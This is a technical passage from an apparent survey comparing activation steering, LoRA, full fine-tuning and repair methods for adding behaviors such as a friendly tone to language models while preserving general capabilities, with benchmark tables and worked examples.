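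Preparing the hypernetwork takes much more work. Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned nine models from the same starting model, then trained a correction network for each on labeled examples of general tasks. A company probably wouldn't do all this to repair one damaged assistant, but it might if it maintained dozens of adapters.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with rank-64 LoRA adapters for three new domains: contract clauses, voice-assistant requests and questions about passages. These are the average scores on 15 general benchmarks:

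| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter loaded | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Adapter loaded, with HyperRepair | 61.2 | 51.2 |
| Adapter unloaded | 63.3 | 57.1 |

Tang and colleagues report that models repaired with HyperRepair reached 93.4% of the starting models' general score. The damaged models were at about 82% before the repair, so HyperRepair recovered roughly 62% of the loss.

The average also hides large differences between skills. On MMLU, the Llama models scored between 28% and 39% after the repair, compared with 64% before fine-tuning and 25% for guessing. Some other scores rose above their original level. Qwen's score on ARC-Challenge rose from 51.4% to 59.9% after training on passages, and to 70.4% after the repair. The correction networks had trained on examples from ARC-Challenge and most of the other benchmarks, so part of the apparent recovery is new learning.

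The gated correction preserved 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' average domain score. Domain scores fell when Tang and colleagues left the correction on for every prompt, so the gate contributed to this result.

A gate that recognizes domain prompts could provide a simpler repair by loading the adapter for those prompts and unloading it for all others. If the gate were always right, this would restore the general scores in the table's last row and keep the full domain score. *HyperRepair* doesn't include this option in its main comparison.

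Both approaches suit a persona that belongs to one product or one kind of request, but not a tone that should appear everywhere. When an unhappy customer asks the support assistant to check a bill, the reply needs both correct arithmetic and a friendly voice. Unloading the adapter would remove that voice, and a correction trained on plain answers might weaken it.

### Letting the starting model write the answer

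In SFT-as-context, the fine-tuned model answers each request first. The starting model then receives the request and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. It writes the final reply. The method needs no further training and no access to weights. With a LoRA adapter, one copy of the model is enough, because the developer can load the adapter for the first answer and unload it for the second.

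The experiments covered 19 fine-tuned models: eight trained on math, eight on code and three on nutrition. These are some of the average results, in percent except for the nutrition error:

| Measure | Starting model | Fine-tuned model | SFT-as-context |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, math models | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| IFEval, math models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| LiveCodeBench, code models | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
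| IFEval, code models | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Nutrition error (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Reply in the user's language, nutrition models | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

On average, the method kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses in general skills. A second attempt alone doesn't explain these results. When the nutrition models reread their own answers before any fine-tuning, their error stayed at 36.6. When the fine-tuned models reread theirs, they replied in the user's language only 1.3% of the time.

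The average loss of 33.2 points after fine-tuning, which the paper reports for general capabilities, comes from unusually heavy training and demanding tests. It is the plain mean of 11 scores:

| Models | General scores | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 3 | 29.3 points |
| Code | 6 | 20.9 points |
| Nutrition | 2 | 75.8 points |

Without the two nutrition scores, the mean is 23.7 points. The nutrition models went through ten epochs of full fine-tuning on 40,000 English meal descriptions. One score measures the language of the reply, and the other measures whether the model recognizes requests unrelated to food. For example, one fine-tuned model responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate estimate.

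Most of the math and code models had learned to write long chains of reasoning, and several of their scores also measure the form of the answer. The multilingual math score, for example, measures whether the model introduces its answer with the right word in the right language, not whether the answer is correct. The 33.2 points are therefore a poor estimate of how much knowledge an assistant would lose from fine-tuning on a few thousand friendly replies.

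A trained tone probably would not survive SFT-as-context, because the starting model writes the final text. That model could take the facts from a friendly draft and state them curtly. It might also treat a trained refusal as an error and answer the request. The developer could instruct it to keep the tone or the refusal, but it would be worth testing whether the same instruction works without any fine-tuning.

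For tone, the reverse order seems more natural. The starting model would work out the answer, and the fine-tuned model would rewrite it in a friendly voice. This is untested, and the rewriting could introduce errors.

### Checking that a repair is better than a weaker update

Any repair that moves a model back toward its starting point will recover some skill and may weaken the trained behavior. Scaling down the fine-tuning update, by multiplying it by a single number less than 1, does this too, so it makes a good comparison. Suppose a repair raises a model's math score from 70% to 77% but lowers its rate of friendly replies from 100% to 88%. The developer should scale the original update until the model also gives 88% friendly replies, then run the same math test. If the scaled model scores 79%, the repair is worse than scaling.

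## What activation steering costs when the weights stay fixed

Activation steering can weaken a model's unrelated skills while the vector is active, but removing the vector restores the starting model exactly.

### Building and adding the vector

The usual recipe is contrastive activation addition. For a friendly tone, it works as follows:

1. Collect questions that each have two answers, one friendly and one curt.
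2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the same point in the answer. Call them h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Average the differences: v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).
4. While the model runs, replace the activation h at that layer with h′ = h + cv, where c is the strength.

Step 3 cancels out whatever the two answers share, such as the topic, and leaves the tone and anything else that differs consistently. If the friendly answers are all longer, for instance, the vector will also push the model toward longer answers. A negative c makes the model curter.

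Steering adds a vector v, scaled by c, to the activation h. If the next matrix in the model is W, its output changes from Wh to Wh + cWv. The extra term is the same for an angry complaint as for a tax calculation, so the weights that do arithmetic receive different inputs even though they haven't changed.

A strong vector can also crowd out the rest of the activation. Models such as Llama rescale their activations to a standard size before each attention or feedforward part. If the added vector is perpendicular to h and η times as long, rescaling leaves the original content at 1/√(1 + η²) of its usual size:

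| Length of added vector relative to h (η) | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |

This calculation suggests that weak steering should do little harm to the model's other skills, and that the harm should at first grow faster than the steering strength. It ignores how later layers use the steering direction, so developers still have to measure the harm at different strengths.

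### How the cost grows with strength

Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, measured such curves for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, they steered the models toward longer or shorter reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's median answer length grew smoothly from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40. From a strength of 60, some answers failed by repeating themselves or hitting the 2,048-token limit.

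Steering shortened answers by at most 12% to 30%, and slightly stronger steering made the models stop immediately and return nothing. An average over the successful answers would leave out these failures, so any results table needs a separate column for the failure rate.

The usable range also varied widely. These are the approximate limits for lengthening, with the strength divided by the typical length of an activation at the steered layer:

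| Model | Typical activation length | Highest strength with few failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 8 | 0.85 |

A steering strength of 40 is safe for Qwen but far above the limit for Llama. Dividing each model's limit by its activation length narrows the gap, but the ratios still differ almost sixfold, so a strength that worked on one model is only a rough guide for another.

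### Setting a capability budget

A developer can decide in advance how much skill the model may lose, then use the strongest steering setting within that limit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and making up facts. Steering each behavior in both directions in each model gave 56 cases.

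For each case, he first chose the layer where steering changed the behavior most. He then tried strengths on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. A strength passed only if the lower confidence limit of the accuracy change stayed within the budget on all three tests. The budgets were 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj froze the strongest setting that passed and tested it on new questions:

| Budget | Cases with any steering | Held up on new data | Share |
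|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With the 1-point budget, no steering strength passed in 32 of the 56 cases, so Raj left those models unsteered. In 23 of the other 24 cases, the behavior held up, meaning that it still moved the right way and all three tests stayed within the budget. Nearly all the failures came from the capability tests.

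Part of the problem with a 1-point tolerance is statistical, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose a harmless vector changes 10% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The paired standard error is √(0.10 / 1,500), or 0.8 points, so the lower confidence limit falls below −1 point and the vector fails the test. Choosing the strongest setting that passes also favors settings that scored well by chance on the first set of questions. A company that wants to guarantee a loss below 1 point needs several thousand questions per test.

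The frozen settings raised the probability of the desired answer by 12.4 points on average, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But these were choices between two given answers. When Raj had the models write freely and another model score the replies from 0 to 4, only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions:

| Behavior | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
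| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Making up facts | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Steering toward refusal produced slightly fewer refusals, and steering against made-up facts produced more made-up facts. The developer of a support assistant should therefore score full replies for friendliness from the start.

### Why MMLU can miss the damage

Raj also tested the settings from the 3-point budget on skills that the budget didn't cover. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points on average. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, rose by 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. But losses on both tests tended to be larger with stronger steering, which would be unlikely if the losses were only noise.

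Bhandari and Wade found a likely reason why a model can pass MMLU but fail at math. In their MMLU test, they took the answer from a single pass through the model, without written working, and added the steering vector only at the last position in the text, so it acted once per question. Accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength they tried. When they added the vector at every position, including those in the question, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%.

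They therefore switched to GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. The vector acts again on each new token, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of the solution. Steering sentiment lowered the models' scores by 2 to 5 points, usually at a strength that produced half the maximum effect on sentiment. These drops are small partly because the procedure chose a weaker setting whenever the drop reached 10 points.

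The same explanation probably applies to Raj's results. MMLU and ARC-Challenge require only one answer choice, while on GSM8K the vector can affect a whole written solution. HellaSwag scores every token of a sentence ending, and in three of Raj's four models it was often the test that limited the steering strength. A developer who steers during generation should include at least one test with long written answers.

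Bhandari and Wade mainly tested whether steering harms other skills more in quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits to save memory. With 8-bit weights, the loss from sentiment steering was within 3 points of the loss at full precision. The 4-bit results were inconclusive, but 4-bit storage alone lowered Mistral-7B's GSM8K score by 18 points. The right baseline is therefore the same quantized model without steering. Otherwise, the developer will attribute damage from quantization to the steering vector.

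### From small losses to sixteen points

Studies that steer personality have reported small losses in other skills. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct up and down on five traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. They capped the steering strength where the fluency of the replies fell below 3.5 out of 5. Across the ten settings, scores changed by −2.2 to +0.5 points on MMLU and by −6 to +2 on ARC-Challenge.

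These figures offer limited reassurance because the tests seem to have been very small. The paper reports using 500 questions for ARC-Challenge, but every score is a multiple of 2 points, which would fit a test of 50 questions. The 6-point drop would then amount to three questions. Most of the MMLU scores fit a test of about 218 questions, too few to rule out a loss of 4 points. Damage to longer answers may also not have shown up in the MMLU scores.

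Agreeableness is the trait closest to a friendly tone. Steering Llama toward it lowered its MMLU score by 0.9 points and did not lower its ARC-Challenge score, but raised the trait score only from 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5. Because Llama was already agreeable, this is only weak evidence of how making a curt assistant warm would affect its other skills.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found much larger losses. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be deceptive or dismissive, then steered it back toward honesty or compassion. They compared three methods:

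- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering measures how far each token's activation lies along the vector. If the value is below a boundary between honest and dishonest responses, it moves the activation to a fixed target. It leaves other tokens alone.
- Mirror steering uses the same boundary but moves an activation in proportion to its distance below it.

The trait scores run from 0 to 100, and MMLU is in percent:

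| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty vector | Compassion | MMLU with compassion vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Uniform | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

Target steering lost 16 points with the honesty vector, more than uniform steering did, even though it was designed to protect ordinary text. Its boundary came from honest and dishonest responses, not from neutral text such as exam questions. In this model, the activations for neutral text happened to fall around or below the boundary, so the method treated them as dishonest.

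Some invented numbers show why mirror steering did less harm. Put the boundary at 0 and the target at 20, and let mirror steering move each activation by 8 times its distance below the boundary:

| Position along the vector | Target steering adds | Mirror steering adds |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, for example an exam question | 21 | 8 |
| −5, for example a lie | 25 | 40 |

Target steering moves the activations for an exam question almost as far as those for a lie. The target actually used was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest response. The same method preserved general capabilities in Qwen3.6-27B with the honesty vector, so the problem was how the boundary fitted one model. A developer can check for this problem with little compute by running a few hundred ordinary prompts and counting how many tokens the method would change.

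Mirror steering preserved the most skill on Llama but restored less honesty than the other methods, so part of its advantage may come from weaker steering. The compassion results are more encouraging, since mirror steering lost almost nothing on MMLU and scored only 4 points below target steering.

Besides hurting MMLU performance, uniform steering made replies more repetitive in long conversations. In ten-turn conversations with the compassion vector, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18%, while it stayed stable with mirror steering. A customer in a long support chat would notice this repetition, but single-question tests would not reveal it.

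### Steering only the first tokens

Another way to limit the side effects is to steer briefly. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at five positions starting there. The effect can continue after steering stops because later tokens depend on the altered activations and on the words already written. In one example, steering a single token made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering.

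One study tested activation steering on Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The target behaviors were refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two answer formats. Steering only a few tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token and preserved more general capability. On OLMo 3 7B, steering five tokens generally gave stronger control than steering one, but somewhat reduced capability. The models wrote up to 1,024 tokens for each MMLU-Pro question, so this test could detect the difference between brief and continuous steering.

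Short steering even worked on the answer formats, where the model had to reason first and apply the format at the end. But Zhu and Zhu chose their settings on only 50 examples and allowed the capability score to fall by up to 20% from its unsteered level. A company would want to use more examples and allow a smaller loss.

Steering fewer tokens can also weaken the effect too much. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the response, the honesty score with uniform steering was 38 instead of 75, and compassion was 62 instead of 78. Their prompts contained instructions to deceive or dismiss the user, and the model processed those instructions before the steering began. An ordinary support prompt contains no such instructions, so brief steering may be enough there.

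For the friendly support assistant, I would start by steering at the last prompt token with low strength, then raise the strength until the replies are friendly enough. If the tone fades in long replies, the developer can extend the steering to five tokens before trying all of them. I would test each setting on the same written math problems and questions containing false beliefs used for a fine-tuned model. I would also test a plain system prompt, because prompting did well on politeness in Zhu and Zhu's tests and needs no access to the model's activations.

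## Comparing steering and fine-tuning at equal behavioral strength

A company that has both a steering vector and a LoRA adapter for a friendly tone will want to know which does less harm to the assistant's other skills. Comparing them at their default settings can't answer this, because the method that preserves more skill may just have changed the tone less. Comparisons of LoRA and full fine-tuning have the same problem.

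There is little direct evidence. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning.

### Matching the behavior before comparing the cost

A developer can extend the earlier procedure for choosing a checkpoint to cover both methods:

1. Use the same friendly and curt replies to build the vector and train the adapter. Tune both methods, trying several layers for the vector and several learning rates for LoRA.
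2. Run the vector at five or more strengths, up to one where the replies break down. Save LoRA checkpoints throughout training, and try scaling down the later ones.
3. Score friendliness and capability at every setting on a validation set. Use the same judge for both methods, and count empty or repetitive replies as unfriendly.
4. Fix the required friendliness. For each method, pick the setting that reaches it with the smallest loss of capability.
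5. Run only the chosen settings on new support questions and new capability questions. Check that friendliness still matches, then compare the capability scores.

A system prompt that asks for friendliness should go through the same steps as a third method.

These invented validation scores show how much the matching can matter:

| Method | Setting | Friendly replies | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 12% | 80% |
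| Steering | strength 2 | 45% | 79% |
| Steering | strength 4 | 70% | 77% |
| Steering | strength 6 | 86% | 71% |
| Steering | strength 8 | 81% | 55% |
| LoRA | step 50 | 44% | 79% |
| LoRA | step 100 | 69% | 78% |
| LoRA | step 200 | 85% | 77% |
| LoRA | step 400 | 96% | 73% |

Suppose the defaults are strength 4 for steering and step 400 for LoRA. Steering then scores 4 points higher in math, but only because it made far fewer replies friendly. If the company needs 85% friendly replies, the right comparison is between strength 6 and step 200, where LoRA scores 6 points higher. If 45% is enough, the two methods lower math scores by the same amount.

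Steering reaches at most 86% friendliness, so it can't meet the company's target if that target is 95%. Above strength 6, the replies start to become incoherent, and friendliness and math both drop. The result for steering at 95% is therefore "not reached", not a large loss in math. Comparing math scores between steering at 86% and LoRA at 96% wouldn't show which method harms math more, because the two levels of friendliness differ.

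Suppose that on new data the steered model gives 84% friendly replies and solves 72% of 1,000 math problems, while the LoRA model gives 86% and solves 77%. The LoRA model solved 100 problems that the steered model missed, and missed 50 that the steered model solved. The paired standard error is 1.2 points, so the 95% range for LoRA's advantage in math is 2.6 to 7.4 points. The 2-point mismatch in friendliness hardly affects this result. Raising the steering strength from 4 to 6 increased friendly replies by 16 points and reduced math accuracy by 6, so adding 2 points of friendliness would reduce the steered model's math accuracy by about 0.75 points.

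Studies that didn't match behavioral strength can still show which method does less harm to other skills. If one method produces more of the behavior and also does less harm, weakening it to match the other should only reduce its harm further, as long as harm grows with strength. If the stronger method does more harm, the results don't show which method would do less at equal strength.

### Steering, LoRA and SFT on 500 concepts

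In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 steering methods, two ways of prompting, LoRA and SFT on two assistants, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each target behavior, the model had to work a particular concept into its replies, whatever the user asked. If the concept were sailing, for instance, a model asked for a cake recipe would have to mention boats. They used 500 concepts, and for each one another model wrote 72 pairs of replies, with the concept in one reply of each pair and not in the other.

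GPT-4o-mini scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each reply expressed the concept. Eleven further measures covered side effects:

- relevance to the user's request, and fluency
- knowledge (MMLU), math, language understanding and instruction following (IFEval)
- truthfulness and two measures of social bias
- harmful answers to jailbreak requests, and refusals of harmless ones

The composite score is the average of the eleven losses, each divided by its measure's range, so a score of 0.10 means an average loss of 10 points on a 100-point scale.

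Their main result is about Prompt Steering, which puts a short instruction about the concept, written by another model, before the user's request. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering without a larger composite loss. The most effective activation method, A-PSR, steers every layer and adjusts the strength for each token. At its chosen strength on the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points, with a composite loss of 0.12.

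This result doesn't depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. In at least 99.8% of a million random weightings, no other method beat Prompt Steering on both concept and side effects. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, the figure was still 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A good system prompt is therefore a sensible first step for a developer who hasn't tried one.

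### How LoRA and SFT compared with steering

The prompting result doesn't show whether steering harms other skills more than a weight update does. Yang and colleagues tested each adjustable steering method at 5 to 14 strengths, but LoRA and SFT at only one, so they didn't match behavioral strength between steering and fine-tuning. Their results still include some near matches. The table gives changes in score from the unmodified model on English requests, with every score on a scale of 0 to 2. DiffMean is the basic steering recipe described earlier, and FLAS uses a trained network to compute the steering from a description of the concept.

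| Model | Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 2B | Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 2B | FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 2B | LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 2B | SFT | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 9B | DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 9B | LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 9B | SFT | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
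| 9B | Prompt Steering | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

On the 2B model, LoRA and FLAS expressed the concept about equally, but LoRA lost less than half as much relevance as FLAS did. On the 9B model, LoRA beat DiffMean, the simple vector that most developers would build first, on all three measures, but A-PSR, a trained steering method, expressed the concept far more strongly than LoRA with almost the same losses. The type of steering seems to matter more than the choice between steering and LoRA.

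At similar behavioral strength, full fine-tuning (SFT) lost more than twice as much relevance as LoRA on both models. This evidence is limited because the SFT scores cover only 13 to 15 concepts, while the LoRA scores cover 50. The SFT learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ may also have contributed to the loss, since full fine-tuning did heavy damage at an eighth of that rate in the medical training by Lin and colleagues.

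The LoRA settings may not have been ideal either. LoRA expressed the concept less strongly on the 9B model than on the 2B model, while Prompt Steering and A-PSR expressed it more strongly on the 9B model. LoRA's learning rate on the 9B model was 0.005, more than five times the rate on the 2B model. The adapters were also small, at rank 4 on one attention matrix in each of four layers. A sweep over checkpoints and scales might have found a LoRA setting with a better balance.

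For a developer training a tone, the larger problem is the target behavior. The instructions for writing the training replies were to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". A model trained on such replies learns to drift off the subject, which accounts for part of the lost relevance. Friendly replies that still answer the question shouldn't have this effect.

The loss of relevance also depended on the language of the request. On the 9B model, LoRA's loss rose from 0.19 in English to an average of 0.51 across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while A-PSR's rose only from 0.20 to 0.27. Both methods expressed the concept at least as strongly as in English. A company that serves customers in several languages should therefore repeat the matched comparison in each one.

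### Why a combined score doesn't match strength

Yang and colleagues built on *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that also covers 500 concepts and compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning. It measures only two side effects, relevance and fluency, and combines them with the concept score C in a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Here I is relevance and F is fluency, and the overall score is zero if any of the three is zero. A method with C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2 gets 1.5, and so does one with C = 2, I = 1 and F = 2, although the first produces the behavior weakly without harming the response and the second produces it strongly but often strays from the subject. Ranking methods by this score is useful for picking an all-round method, but it doesn't compare them at equal behavioral strength. Yang and colleagues used the same score to choose each method's strength, which is why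 the rows in the table above have such different concept scores.

The judge's scores are also noisy. In a check for AxBench, ratings of how clearly a reply expresses a concept correlated only moderately, at 0.58 between the model judge and human raters and 0.57 among the human raters. Matching two methods on such a score takes several hundred replies.

### LoRA against steering in attention

*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) compares LoRA with several steering methods, including a new one called SKOP, which is designed to prevent one kind of damage to the model's attention mechanism.

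At each position, attention compares a query q with a key k for every earlier token, and the model draws more on tokens with a higher q · k. Query steering adds a vector r, times a strength λ, to the query. The gap in score between two tokens a and b then changes in proportion to

λ r · (kₐ − k_b)

Suppose a is a price in the user's question, b is a filler word, and kₐ − k_b = (0, 2). With r = (3, −1), the gap shrinks by 2λ, so the model pays less attention to the price. Removing r's second component leaves (3, 0), which no longer affects the gap but keeps 95% of r's length.

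SKOP does this for real attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part. It runs ordinary examples through the model to find which tokens each head relies on. It then removes the components that would cause the disturbance in the 20% of heads where steering would disturb these tokens most.

Luo and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B toward power-seeking and tested it on 100 math problems. With ordinary query steering, the model's answer to a problem about a pizza delivery that costs $15 was that the cost of the pizza wasn't provided. It made this kind of mistake on 11 problems, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. With SKOP, it made the mistake once and scored 70%. The power-seeking scores were 2.50 and 2.43 out of 4, so this is nearly a comparison at equal strength, though between two steering methods.

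For the comparison with LoRA, they used four target behaviors: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction) and truthfulness. They measured general capability on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and GSM8K. These are averages for Llama, with the first three behaviors scored from 1 to 4 and the rest from 0 to 100. CAA is contrastive activation addition, applied here to every layer:

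| Method | Three behaviors | Truthfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.83 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 2.29 | 55.4 | 34.2 |
| CAA | 2.46 | 76.8 | 20.3 |
| Query steering | 2.61 | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| SKOP | 2.60 | 65.9 | 55.5 |

SKOP had a stronger effect than LoRA on every behavior and kept more of every skill, and the same was true on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. This LoRA setup therefore did worse than SKOP, even though the two were not matched for behavioral strength.

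CAA and ordinary query steering produced more of the behavior than LoRA but did more damage to other skills, so it is unclear how they compare with LoRA at equal behavioral strength. Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength that maximized each behavior, which is also where these methods do the most damage. A weaker vector might have matched LoRA's behavior with less damage.

In another experiment, they applied query steering to only a fifth of the heads and got a truthfulness score of 54.5, close to LoRA's 55.4. The average of HellaSwag and GSM8K was 43.8, compared with 40.8 for LoRA and 72.9 for the unsteered model. With SKOP's correction on those heads, truthfulness was 53.5 and the average was 66.9. The comparison is rough because LoRA's 40.8 covers all four behaviors, while the other figures cover only truthfulness. Still, the results suggest that LoRA and plain query steering reduce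 other skills by about the same amount here, and that the correction accounts for most of SKOP's advantage.

### What happened as the examples increased

In a case study on truthfulness, Luo and colleagues also varied the number of examples, using the same number to build the steering vectors as to train LoRA. At every size, the LoRA-trained model was less truthful than the steered one. Its general capability kept falling as the number of examples grew, while that of the model steered with SKOP stayed close to the unsteered level.

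More examples probably affect the two methods differently because a steering vector is an average, so additional examples make it more accurate but not much longer. In LoRA, more examples usually mean more training steps. A developer can stop LoRA training early, so the result could reflect the length of training as much as the method.

Several other features of the study limit what it can say about LoRA in general:

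- It covers one behavior and one model. Luo and colleagues themselves say that it isn't an exhaustive comparison with fine-tuning.
- The contrastive data were small. TruthfulQA answers are also short, so LoRA may have learned to answer without working, which would hurt GSM8K more than a lost skill would.
- The adapter had rank 16 and changed only the query and key matrices. Attention-only adapters learned less well in the experiments by Biderman and colleagues and Thinking Machines.
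- SKOP used up to 4,000 ordinary examples to find which attention patterns to protect, including GSM8K problems. LoRA had no such help.

The last difference would be easy to remove by training a LoRA adapter with a KL penalty on the same 4,000 examples. That run would show whether steering itself does less harm or whether SKOP benefits from having general data. The case study shows that a standard LoRA configuration can do worse than a carefully protected vector, but it is not evidence that an ordinary vector would beat a well-tuned adapter.

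### Writing both methods as one update

The matched comparison treats steering and LoRA as two versions of the same kind of change. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, make this exact. If a matrix W and a constant b turn the activation h into Wh + b, both methods add something with an adjustable multiplier m:

LoRA: Wh + b + m BAh

Steering: Wh + b + m v

They measured the effect of m with pairs of answers to the same question, one showing the target behavior and one showing its opposite. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

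preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference is the model's leaning toward the behavior. Utility is meant to capture whether the model still gives a sensible answer of either kind. Suppose the friendly answer has a probability of 0.03 and the curt one 0.01. Preference is log 3 = 1.10 and utility is −3.18. If stronger steering changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −4.60 because the model now favors other text, which may be nonsense. (Real answers are much less likely than this, because they contain many tokens.)

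Xu and colleagues varied m for steering vectors, LoRA and direct training of one matrix, in a Gemma and a Qwen model. For all three methods, preference rose in a nearly straight line at first and then levelled off, while utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on either side. The researchers suggest that a large m pushes activations outside the region that the later layers learned to handle in training.

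Xu and colleagues plotted preference and utility against the multiplier m, but a multiplier of 2 may be a small change for one method and a large one for another. Methods with similarly shaped curves may therefore lose different amounts of utility for the same gain in preference. To compare them at equal strength, a developer would plot utility against preference and read off each method's utility at the same preference. Even then, utility doesn't measure capability directly. It falls if the model gives an equally good answer in different words, and it may miss a loss in arithmetic skill if the answers contain no arithmetic.

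### Turning an adapter into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, convert a trained LoRA adapter into a steering vector. They scale the adapter by s and calculate how fast the activation at one layer changes as s rises from zero. Averaging this rate of change over many prompts gives the vector. The approximation introduces two errors:

- The activation doesn't change in a straight line as s grows. The limit on this error is ½Ks², where K depends on how sharply the line curves. For a fixed K, halving s cuts the limit to a quarter.
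- The adapter's effect differs from prompt to prompt, while the vector's is always the same.

The first error suggests that an adapter and its vector should behave much alike when the behavior is mild, and may differ more when it is strong. The second error could affect other skills. Suppose, as an invented example, that the adapter shifts an activation by 1.0 on support questions and by 0.2 on math problems. The vector, averaged over equally many prompts of each kind, shifts the activation by 0.6 on both. To match the adapter on support questions, the developer has to multiply the vector by 1.67, which also raises the shift on math problems to 1.0, five times the adapter's.

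At equal strength, a fixed vector would therefore disturb unrelated prompts more than an adapter that has learned to respond mainly to support questions. If the tone should appear on every prompt, training doesn't push the adapter to be selective, and the difference should be smaller. This prediction comes from a linear approximation, and a larger shift doesn't always cause a larger loss. It would be a good one to test because the vector and the adapter come from the same training run.

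Steering can also be done in the weights. Fierro and Roger (2025) propose contrastive weight steering, which trains one copy of a model toward a behavior and another toward its opposite, then adds the difference between the two weight changes:

W = W₀ + c (ΔW₊ − ΔW₋)

Suppose friendly training changes a weight by 0.05 and curt training on the same prompts changes it by 0.01. Both changes may include 0.03 from the training itself, with the friendly tone adding 0.02 and the curt tone subtracting 0.02. Subtracting the curt change from the friendly one removes the common part and leaves 0.04, which c = 0.5 scales to 0.02. This is the opposite-tone control applied to weights instead of test scores. Real changes won't split so neatly, but a developer who has already trained a friendly and a curt model can add this method to the matched comparison by trying several values of c.

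### Choosing a method for the task

No published result shows how these methods rank for producing a tone, a persona or a refusal pattern, so the choice depends on the circumstances. In nearly all cases, a system prompt should be the first thing to try.

For a slight change of tone, a simple vector and a LoRA adapter may harm other skills about equally, and the vector is quicker to build. For a strong or unusual persona, LoRA is the safer choice. On the concepts tested, DiffMean at its best overall setting produced well under two thirds as much of the behavior as LoRA. Trained steering methods such as A-PSR can produce stronger behavior than simple vectors, but having to train them removes much of the convenience.

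A steering vector suits a behavior whose strength should vary from one request to the next. Developers can also scale or unload a LoRA adapter, so the need to vary strength is mainly a reason to avoid full fine-tuning. If the behavior should always be on, LoRA is more practical than steering because developers can merge the adapter into the weights and run the model with ordinary software.

**How many examples there are.** Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with only 24 labeled replies per concept. These are the gains in the combined score, which runs from 0 to 2:

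| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.79 | 1.06 |
| A-PSR | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| SFT | 0.37 | 0.32 |
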